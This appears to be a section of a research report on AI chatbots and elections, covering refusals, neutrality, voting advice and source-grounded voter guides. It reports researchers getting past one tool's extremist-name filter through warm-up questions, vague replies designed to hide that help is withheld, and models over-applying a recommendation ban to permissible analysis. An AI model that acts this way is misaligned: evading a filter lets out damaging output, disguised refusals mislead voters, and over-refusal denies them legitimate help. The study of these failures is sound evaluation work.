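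The companies write these rules themselves. OpenAI asked members of the public to rank four possible replies to each of a set of prompts, then compared their rankings with those of a model applying the Model Spec. This can show where the rules conflict with people's preferences, but the public doesn't decide what the rules are. OpenAI acknowledged that the rules leave room for interpretation, so the results depend partly on which model applies them. Under one rule, a model should generally fulfill requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum". This is easy to apply when someone wants an essay in favor of lower taxes, but much less clear when they ask which candidate to support.

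Van der Burgt told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that neither his agency nor journalists could work out exactly why a chatbot gave a particular answer. The makers of voting advice applications, by contrast, usually publish their methods.

### How people react to refusals

The most detailed evidence on refusals comes from outside politics. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 Americans rate eight replies each, for a total of 3,840 ratings. Participants read a request and a motive to imagine. For example, they might want classic jokes for a coffee-table book, or for use in offending people. They then saw one of five kinds of reply, which GPT-4o had written in advance:

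- a full answer
- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal that offered related information instead
- a vague, partial answer.

People liked full answers best and flat refusals least. The vague replies scored lower than full answers on helpfulness, satisfaction, transparency and willingness to use the chatbot again, but the drop was less than half as large as for flat refusals. Refusals that gave a reason or offered related information fell in between. Giving a reason worked slightly better than offering related information, particularly for transparency.

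Zheng and colleagues recommend the vague replies, but the success of these replies is a warning for political questions. The researchers designed them to look cooperative while withholding specific information, with no sign of a refusal. The voter choosing a mayor might be told, "People often consider taxes, transportation and experience," and could easily conclude that the chatbot had nothing more to offer. Participants rated the vague replies as more transparent than flat refusals, even though a flat refusal at least reveals that the chatbot is holding something back.

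The requests covered offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information and privacy, but none concerned elections. The study measured satisfaction and similar reactions, not whether people trusted a particular claim. Participants' ratings varied more with whether a reply matched their expectations than with the motive they had to imagine. Voters might therefore resent a refusal more than these participants did if they see their question as harmless, or mind it less if they already expect chatbots to stay out of politics.

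The experiment in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* is closer to politics. Before discussing a social issue online with another person, its 83 participants prepared by talking with a chatbot that agreed with them, opposed them or presented both sides. The opposing chatbot lost people's trust, but its users were the most likely to change their opinions in the discussion. Those who had talked to the agreeing chatbot used more agreeable language with the other person.

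Trust and influence therefore went in opposite directions. A company that wants its chatbot to avoid swaying voters can't judge the chatbot's influence by how much users trust it. The groups averaged fewer than 30 people, so modest differences between them could easily be due to chance. And none of the chatbots refused to answer or recommended a candidate.

The experiment by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall was much larger and found that people trusted neutral answers more, but it too was about issues, not candidates. No published study appears to have randomly assigned voters to a refusal, a referral, a balanced answer or a recommendation in the same race. Claims about which reply voters would trust most or find most helpful are still guesses based on related research.

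### Does restraint protect voters?

The Dutch authority wants companies to prevent their chatbots from giving any voting advice. It is mainly concerned that people may unknowingly vote for a party that doesn't suit them. A popular chatbot can make the same mistake for everyone who asks, whereas bad advice from friends and relatives favors different parties and partly cancels out.

Suppose 3% of voters follow a chatbot's advice, and it recommends one party to 30% of them when that party is the best match for only 20%. If they would otherwise have voted for their best match, the party gains 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.003, or 0.3% of the national vote, which is about half a seat in the 150-seat Dutch parliament. This wouldn't change the outcome of most elections, but it could change a close one, and no individual voter would have reason to suspect that the advice was skewed.

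Candidates can also influence chatbots' advice. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the *Times* that chatbots probably favor candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. Campaign strategists have begun publishing material in formats that suit chatbots, such as bullet points. David Rand, whose experiments on warnings are described earlier, said that chatbots tend to mirror users' biases, which could make a recommendation seem more independent than it is.

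However, balanced answers don't remove these influences. If Rivera has published a detailed transportation plan and Cole has a one-page website, a chatbot that recommends nobody will probably still describe Rivera's ideas more fully, leaving the voter to choose with less information about Cole.

Van der Burgt compared voting advice to questions about improvised weapons, which chatbots decline to answer. The comparison is weak, because instructions for a weapon are dangerous even when they are accurate. The authority objects that chatbots' voting advice is unreliable and that nobody can check how the chatbot produced it, but both faults could in principle be fixed. The authority also approves of the Dutch tools StemWijzer and Kieskompas, which show people which parties fit their preferences. It says this isn't voting advice, but someone who sees a party at the top of the list may not notice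 the difference.

Jianlong Zhu, lead author of the Saarland study, has a deeper objection. He told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that voters should never delegate the decision of how to vote, "let alone [to] a machine". Zhu thinks they should ask about parties instead of requesting recommendations. This would rule out even accurate recommendations, but chatbots could still explain policies.

Refusing has drawbacks as well. Velez said it was important to consider what voters would do otherwise, since most won't spend hours researching their options at a county clerk's office. A voter with 61 candidates to choose from may guess, skip the race or follow an advertisement. Some will switch to a chatbot with fewer restrictions. Refusals also affect people unequally, since users who know how to rephrase a question can get around them.

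Balance can do harm when the facts are settled. Google's rules for Gemini give the example of a user who asks for arguments that the moon landing was fake. Gemini is supposed to explain why the claim is wrong, give the facts, and only then mention some popular arguments for it. Giving both sides equal weight might look neutral, but it would make the answer less accurate. The same applies to claims of mass voter fraud.

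Someone still has to decide what counts as settled, and political disputes are often about that. If a user asks whether governments should budget like households, a chatbot pushes an opinion if it treats the question entirely as fact, but leaves out relevant evidence if it treats it entirely as opinion.

### Trying a middle course

A chatbot could answer the factual parts of the question, point out where the voter has to make a choice of values, explain why it won't go further, and offer a next step. For the race between Rivera and Cole, the reply might be:

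> Rivera would raise the property tax to add bus routes. Cole would freeze the tax and repair roads. I found a cost estimate for Rivera's plan but none for Cole's. I won't pick one for you, because the choice depends on how much you value better buses, better roads and lower taxes. If you rank those, I can show you where each candidate agrees with you.

*A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* (Villaplana and Malý, 2026) presents PRIMARYCAN, a set of instructions that anyone can paste into Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini to compare candidates in a party primary. The model must not recommend a candidate or predict the winner. If users press for a recommendation, it should reply that the vote is their decision and that they may have local knowledge that it lacks.

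The instructions also require the model to separate facts from interpretations and to state whether the evidence on each candidate is abundant, moderate or scarce. That would help when one candidate is better documented than the other, because voters would at least know that a description may be thin because there are few sources. To avoid false balance, the model applies the same criteria to every candidate without forcing the results to match. If one candidate faces a court case and the other doesn't, the profiles should show that difference.

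In earlier versions, models sometimes applied the ban on recommendations to useful analysis too, such as how an eliminated candidate's supporters might vote in a runoff. Villaplana and Malý therefore added a list of what is allowed. Under the new version, a model could answer much of Taylor's tactical question by explaining how a top-two primary works and what might decide it, without telling her to vote for Bass.

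This approach still depends on accurate facts. If the chatbots in the Dutch test had too little information about the CDA to recommend it to its own typical voters, they might also describe its policies badly. Voters could check a stated position against the party's manifesto more easily than they could check a bare recommendation, but experiments with links suggest that few would. Villaplana and Malý also found that a model checking its own output misses some systematic errors. They provide a second set of instructions for another model to check the output, though both models can make the same mistake.

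Companies may also hesitate because people in Zheng and colleagues' experiment preferred a vague reply to an honest refusal with a reason. A company that tries to maximize satisfaction would therefore have an incentive to be vague about where its chatbot stops helping. The middle course might overcome this by giving voters more information than either reply did, but nobody has tested it. Villaplana and Malý tried their toolkit on five cases but have not yet evaluated it with real users.

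A proper trial would ask voters in a real local race to write down their priorities, then randomly assign them to one of the four original replies or to the middle course. Researchers would then measure how well voters knew the candidates' positions, whether their choice fit their priorities, and how often they accepted a wrong claim. A flat refusal would do well on the last measure simply because it contains no claims to accept, so researchers would have to consider that measure together with what voters had learned.

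## Voter guides that answer only from checked sources

A chatbot that compares candidates without choosing one still has to get their positions right. Several teams have tried to improve chatbots' accuracy by giving them chosen documents, such as an official voter guide or the parties' manifestos, and telling them to answer from those. In tests, these chatbots have helped people find information, but some have misstated what a party stands for. They also leave questions unanswered when the documents don't cover them.

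### From a ballot question to an answer

In November 2024, Californians voted on Proposition 32, which would have raised the state's minimum wage to $18 an hour by 2026. Suppose a voter asks a source-grounded chatbot what would happen to the wage after that. A typical system works like this:

1. Before anyone asks a question, the developers choose the documents, in this case the state's official voter guide.
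2. A program cuts the guide into short passages and converts each one into a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. The program converts the voter's question in the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to it. With luck, one of them is the paragraph on inflation.
4. The language model receives these passages along with the question and an instruction to use nothing else. It writes that the wage would rise with US inflation, unless inflation exceeded 3.5%.
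5. The chatbot links the answer to the passage so that the voter can check it.
6. If none of the passages contains the answer, the chatbot declines to give one.

It is hard to make a chatbot decline only the questions its guide doesn't answer. Some passage in the guide will always be the closest match, even if the voter asks about the weather, so the developers have to set a cutoff or let the model judge whether the passage is relevant. If the standard is too strict, the chatbot will decline questions that the guide answers, and if it is too loose, the chatbot will base answers on passages that don't address the question.

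### BallotBot against California's official guide

Ash and colleagues built BallotBot on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and gave it the official guide's text on three measures: one on rent control, one on penalties for theft and drug crimes, and Proposition 32. In October 2024, they recruited 1,463 California voters through Prolific and assigned each person one measure and either BallotBot or a web version of the guide.

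Participants answered five multiple-choice questions with their source open beside them, earning 20 cents for each correct answer. The answers to two of the questions were in the guide's first page or two on the measure. The other three questions, which the researchers called in-depth, required reading further.

| | Official guide | BallotBot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic questions answered correctly | 82% | 81% |
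| In-depth questions answered correctly | 76% | 89% |
| Average time per basic question | 53 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Average time per in-depth question | 68 seconds | 61 seconds |

BallotBot more than halved the errors on in-depth questions but made no clear difference on basic ones. Whether it saved time is less certain, because the saving on in-depth questions was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to very slow participants.

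The quiz also suited a chatbot. Participants pasted in a question from the survey in about 35% of their 6,805 queries, whereas voters at home have to think of their own. The researchers had also worded the answers so that guide users couldn't easily find them with a text search. When participants looked up questions they had written themselves, BallotBot users spent about 44 seconds and guide users 25, but both groups reported finding an answer about 73% of the time. Ash and colleagues interpret the extra time as greater engagement, though it may also have taken longer to get an answer from a chatbot.

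BallotBot declined to answer about 11% of queries, replying that the information was "not available in the retrieved data". The guide contained the answers to all the quiz questions, so in some of these cases BallotBot may have failed to find the right passage.

The researchers marked quiz answers correct if they matched California's voter guide, but the guide includes arguments by each measure's supporters and opponents, so a correct answer wasn't always a fact. One question asked how the minimum wage affects small businesses and local communities "according to Proposition 32". The researchers counted the supporters' claim that it would boost spending and create jobs as correct, and the opponents' claim that it would hurt small businesses by raising costs as wrong. Both groups answered the same questions, so this scoring probably doesn't explain BallotBot's advantage. But it shows how a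 partisan claim from an official document can be treated as fact when the side that made it isn't named.

### Fewer mistakes, but not better judgment

Ash and colleagues also report that BallotBot reduced overconfidence, which they define as being highly certain of a wrong answer. On in-depth questions, it fell by 13.6 percentage points, from 24.8% to 11.2%. But errors fell by almost the same amount (13.7 points), and average confidence hardly changed.

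BallotBot users seem to have been overconfident less often because they made fewer mistakes. The result doesn't show that they got better at recognizing their mistakes. The exact figures also need caution, because guide users' overconfidence rate is slightly higher than their error rate of 24.3%, which would be impossible if both were shares of the same answers.

Participants also named the payment they would want for answering one more question, and a random half saw their quiz scores first. Among people who had known little about their measure and saw their scores, BallotBot users asked for about 41 cents and guide users for 47. Among those who didn't see their scores, the two groups asked for about the same amount. People may not have realized how much BallotBot was helping until they saw their scores, much as participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues needed feedback to tell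 good assistants from bad ones.

The benefits didn't last. About a week later, 1,169 participants took another quiz without either source, and both groups got about 66% right. They were also equally likely to misjudge their own answers. Participants who had reopened BallotBot during the week scored about 9 points higher than other BallotBot users, but they chose to reopen it and may have been more interested in the measure. Forgetting may not matter much if voters can use the tool while filling out their ballots.

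After the election, the researchers found no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted. Turnout had little room to rise, since 93% of guide users reported voting for president. BallotBot users were about 9 percentage points more likely to report voting yes on rent control and on the crime measure, but each comparison included fewer than 250 people, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The study was too small to rule out a substantial influence on votes.

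*Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) similarly reports that, in three experiments with young adults, a chatbot that drew on official party documents improved participants' knowledge of where parties stood but had weaker effects on which party they preferred.

### The Stanford guide and its ratings

Researchers at Stanford University built another voter guide for the 2024 election using data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan online encyclopedia of American politics. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a preregistered experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. People who used the guide rated it as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Compared with a group that used whatever source of election information they preferred, they reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility toward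 the other party. They also chose candidates who better matched their policy views.

The summary doesn't give the size of these effects, so the increase in intention to vote could be large or barely noticeable. Intentions are also easier to change than behavior, and the researchers don't report whether more of these people voted.

The ratings measure trust, not accuracy. People who use a voter guide because they don't know the candidates can't easily tell when it is wrong about one, so measuring the guide's accuracy would require an audit.

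The better match between voters and candidates is more informative because it compares people's choices with their own stated views. But if the guide misdescribed a candidate's policies, a voter could choose a candidate who only seems to match their views. The value of this measure depends on where the researchers got the candidates' positions. If they used the same Ballotpedia data as the guide, an error in the data would affect both the guide and the measure.

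*A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026), an article on the same experiment, adds that a national survey found many Americans open to using AI for voter information but worried about accuracy and bias. It calls for transparency and independent evaluation.

### Two German tools that promised neutrality

Researchers at TU Dortmund University used Germany's federal election of February 2025 to check two such tools, Wahl.Chat and WAHLWEISE. Both drew on party manifestos and promised neutral or objective answers, and WAHLWEISE told users they could "be sure" of voting for the party that truly represented their interests. The researchers had an unusually good standard for comparison because the parties had given Wahl-O-Mat their own positions on its 38 statements. They could ask each tool what a party thought of a statement and compare the reply with the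 party's own answer.

*A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* reports how each tool answered 380 questions about five parties, counting two wordings of each question. Wahl.Chat's answers differed from the party's own in 25% of cases, and WAHLWEISE's in 54%. In most of Wahl.Chat's deviations, either the tool or the party was neutral and the other was not. Wahl.Chat gave the opposite of the party's position in 5.5% of cases, or about 21 answers.

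Some of those reversals came from faulty reasoning about a real policy. The pro-business FDP told Wahl-O-Mat that new heating systems running entirely on fossil fuels should remain legal. Wahl.Chat described the party's enthusiasm for innovation and climate-friendly heating, inferred that the party might oppose such systems, and answered "no" to the yes-or-no version of the question. A user who checked the manifesto might well have found that enthusiasm in the text and accepted the wrong conclusion.

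WAHLWEISE also failed to use relevant information. It answered that the center-left SPD took no clear position on continuing military aid to Ukraine. The party, which then led the government, had explicitly supported this aid in its manifesto.

The wording of the question often changed WAHLWEISE's answer. One version of each question offered "neutral" as an option, and the other asked only whether the party agreed. For 99 of the 190 combinations of party and statement, WAHLWEISE switched from agreement or neutrality to disagreement when the researchers used the second wording. It never switched in the other direction. A voter who asked only once would not have known that the wording mattered.

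The 54% includes some replies that were not errors, however. For WAHLWEISE, the researchers counted a refusal, or a reply that the party had no clear position, as "neutral". If the party had taken a side, such a reply counted as a deviation, even when the manifesto contained nothing on the subject and declining was correct. WAHLWEISE also blocked the statement about abortion for every party. These replies were unhelpful, but would not have misled voters about a party as badly as a reversed position.

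The most alarming errors required a deliberate trick. WAHLWEISE blocked many questions containing the names of extremist groups, but the researchers got past the filter by first asking about education and digitization. It then named the FDP as the party most likely to share the values of a banned far-right group, on the grounds that both were supposedly liberal and cosmopolitan. Few voters would ask such a question, but a campaigner could ask it to get a damaging screenshot.

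Both tools ran on models that companies have since replaced, and the researchers could no longer reproduce all of the Wahl.Chat results about a week after the main test. Newer models may draw fewer bad inferences, but a manifesto still won't address every question.

### Answering more questions or using better sources

In summer 2026, Iceland was preparing for an August 29 referendum on whether to resume talks on joining the European Union. Evrópuvefur, a government-funded service run by the University of Iceland, planned to use AI to answer the public's questions about the EU. Before its launch, *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of doing this.

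Google's Gemini answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 of the service's expert-written articles and once by searching the web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers. They judged, among other things, whether each one answered the question and whether it was fit to publish with minor edits. They also flagged sources they considered unfit.

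The web answers addressed the question in 91.5% of reviews, compared with 48.5% for answers from the articles. When an answer from the articles failed to address the question, it nearly always included a statement that the material was insufficient. But when the articles covered a question, reviewers considered the answer publishable 87% of the time, compared with 72% for web answers.

| Out of 100 reviews | Chosen articles | Web search |
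|---|---|---|
| Answered the question, publishable with minor edits | 42 | 66 |
| Answered the question, not publishable | 6 | 26 |
| Did not answer the question | 52 | 9 |

The figures are rounded, so the last column adds up to 101. Web search produced about 50% more good answers than the chosen articles did, but four times as many answers that reviewers would not have published. Which method is better depends on what people do when they get no answer. Answering only from the chosen articles does less harm if people then consult a reliable source, but declining to answer may not protect them if they give up or ask another chatbot.

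Reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers (65 of 187), and about four in five of those flags were for untrustworthiness. The rate for the chosen articles was 6%, but reviewers could flag those only for being outdated, so the two rates measure different things. Most flags also reflect one person's judgment. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that experts on European affairs may lean toward the EU, and the reviewers could see which method had produced each answer.

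Users would have had trouble spotting these weak sources by reading the answers. Web answers with a flagged source were not significantly worse than the others at addressing the question, staying on topic, reading well or avoiding made-up facts. Reviewers considered them less fit to publish (47%, against 81%), but most users lack the reviewers' expertise and haven't been told to examine every source.

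The articles also had a weakness, because the service had not updated them since 2013. A source that was correct when checked can become outdated. For example, a chatbot limited to a 2023 Minnesota voter guide would still give the old rule about who can witness an absentee ballot, with a genuine official document to support it.

A service could combine the two methods by searching its own articles first and the web only when the articles contain no answer. In the Icelandic test, reviewers assessed both answers to 179 of the questions, and web search answered 82 that the articles had left unanswered. *CivicChats*, a post by researchers at the University of Chicago and the Australian National University, describes an American chatbot for ballot measures that can use both Ballotpedia's vetted information and the open web. When a service mixes sources this way, users need to see which parts of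 an answer came from the web, or they may trust those parts as much as the rest.

### Who chooses the sources

Someone has to decide which documents count as reliable, and that decision can favor a side. In the Icelandic study, reviewers often flagged a broadcaster that openly opposed the EU. In surveys, its audience leaned right and nationalist, and few Icelanders considered it independent of political interests. Excluding the broadcaster might make the answers more accurate, but opponents of EU membership could reasonably object if a government-funded service left out one of their main outlets shortly before a referendum on membership.

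California's guide deals with this problem by including both sides. State officials supply a neutral analysis, and each measure's supporters and opponents contribute arguments and rebuttals. Party manifestos are similarly hard to accuse of bias, because each party writes its own. But voters get only what the parties want to tell them, and a party won't mention in its manifesto that it broke its last promises.

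American tools depend more on outside organizations. The Stanford team is now working with VoteMate, a nonprofit whose tool puts an AI chat beside a voter's own ballot. VoteMate uses data from Ballotpedia, Democracy Works and Congress.gov. In *Making Democracy Doable* (Richie, 2026), VoteMate's founder, Alex Iovine, discusses how little information voters can find about local races as local news declines. According to Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation*, another team is working with state officials on chatbots that answer from each state's election laws and procedures.

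In October 2026, the group Hacks/Hackers started the Voter Guide Commons, which lets chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT quote and link to newsrooms' voter guides. It began with Wisconsin Watch and Planet Detroit and hoped to attract at least 50 publishers, including at least one in every state. *Hacks/Hackers Launches Voter Guide Commons to Feed Newsroom Guides Into AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a newsroom can join if it does original, independent reporting and follows an ethics policy. These rules would exclude the kind of AI-generated voter guide that led ChatGPT to make errors about Burke County, Georgia, but they don't settle whether a newsroom that endorses candidates should qualify.

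Merely telling a chatbot which sources to prefer has little effect. Einarsson and colleagues gave Gemini a list of trusted websites for its web searches, and the share of citations that went to those sites rose only from 12% to 21%. The list came from a fact-checking project by a single doctoral student. The researchers would rather have services disclose their sources and measure how trustworthy those sources are than impose a fixed list. They also suggest letting users choose which sources a chatbot may search, though people could then choose only sources they agree with.

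### Who checks the tools, and whether anyone certifies them

Most of the evidence on these tools comes from people who helped build them or supplied their data.

| Tool | Main sources | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|
| BallotBot | California's official guide | Its developers |
| Stanford guide | Ballotpedia | Its developers, with a Ballotpedia director on the project team |
| CivicChats | Ballotpedia and the web | Its developers, partly with an AI grader |
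| Evrópuvefur | Its own articles or the web | A team that included the service's staff, with paid reviewers |
| Wahl.Chat and WAHLWEISE | Party manifestos | Outside researchers |

The outside test produced the worst results, but this doesn't show that the other researchers were too lenient with their own work. The German tools may have been worse, and the test was demanding. Several of the other researchers also published unflattering findings, such as BallotBot's lack of a lasting effect. Still, developers choose which questions to ask and what to measure, and a tool can do well on a quiz about its own documents while failing on the questions voters ask.

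Stanford Impact Labs plans to compare VoteMate with leading general chatbots on accuracy, neutrality and which election questions they will answer. The comparison would fill the largest gap in the evidence on the Stanford guide, although VoteMate's chief executive is on the team. The CivicChats researchers are running a preregistered study of how well voters understand a measure and can justify their position on it, and will follow up after a month.

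One of the Saarland interviewees wanted an outside company to certify such tools as neutral, and the TU Dortmund researchers called for "rigorous certification and validation". No independent body appears to certify AI voter guides yet. The Voter Guide Commons comes closest, but it sets standards for publishers and doesn't vouch for what a chatbot writes based on their guides.

Small technical changes can alter a tool's answers, which would make certification difficult in practice. In the Icelandic study, the web-search version never cited RÚV, the country's most widely used news source, in its 287 answers. A few days later, the researchers ran the same model on the same questions with a nearly identical prompt but a different citation format, and RÚV appeared 50 times. A certificate would therefore have to apply to one version of a tool for a limited period, with new tests after every significant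 change.

A seal would also be more useful if the certifier published test results with it. The certifier could ask the tool questions its developers haven't seen, word each one several ways, and report separate rates for false answers, reversed positions and refusals, broken down by party. Voters could then see, for example, that a tool rarely reverses a party's position but can't answer a third of questions about local races. An election authority could run these tests, but it might have a conflict of interest, since in many American states the chief election official is an elected partisan, and some states may soon have their own chatbots to defend.
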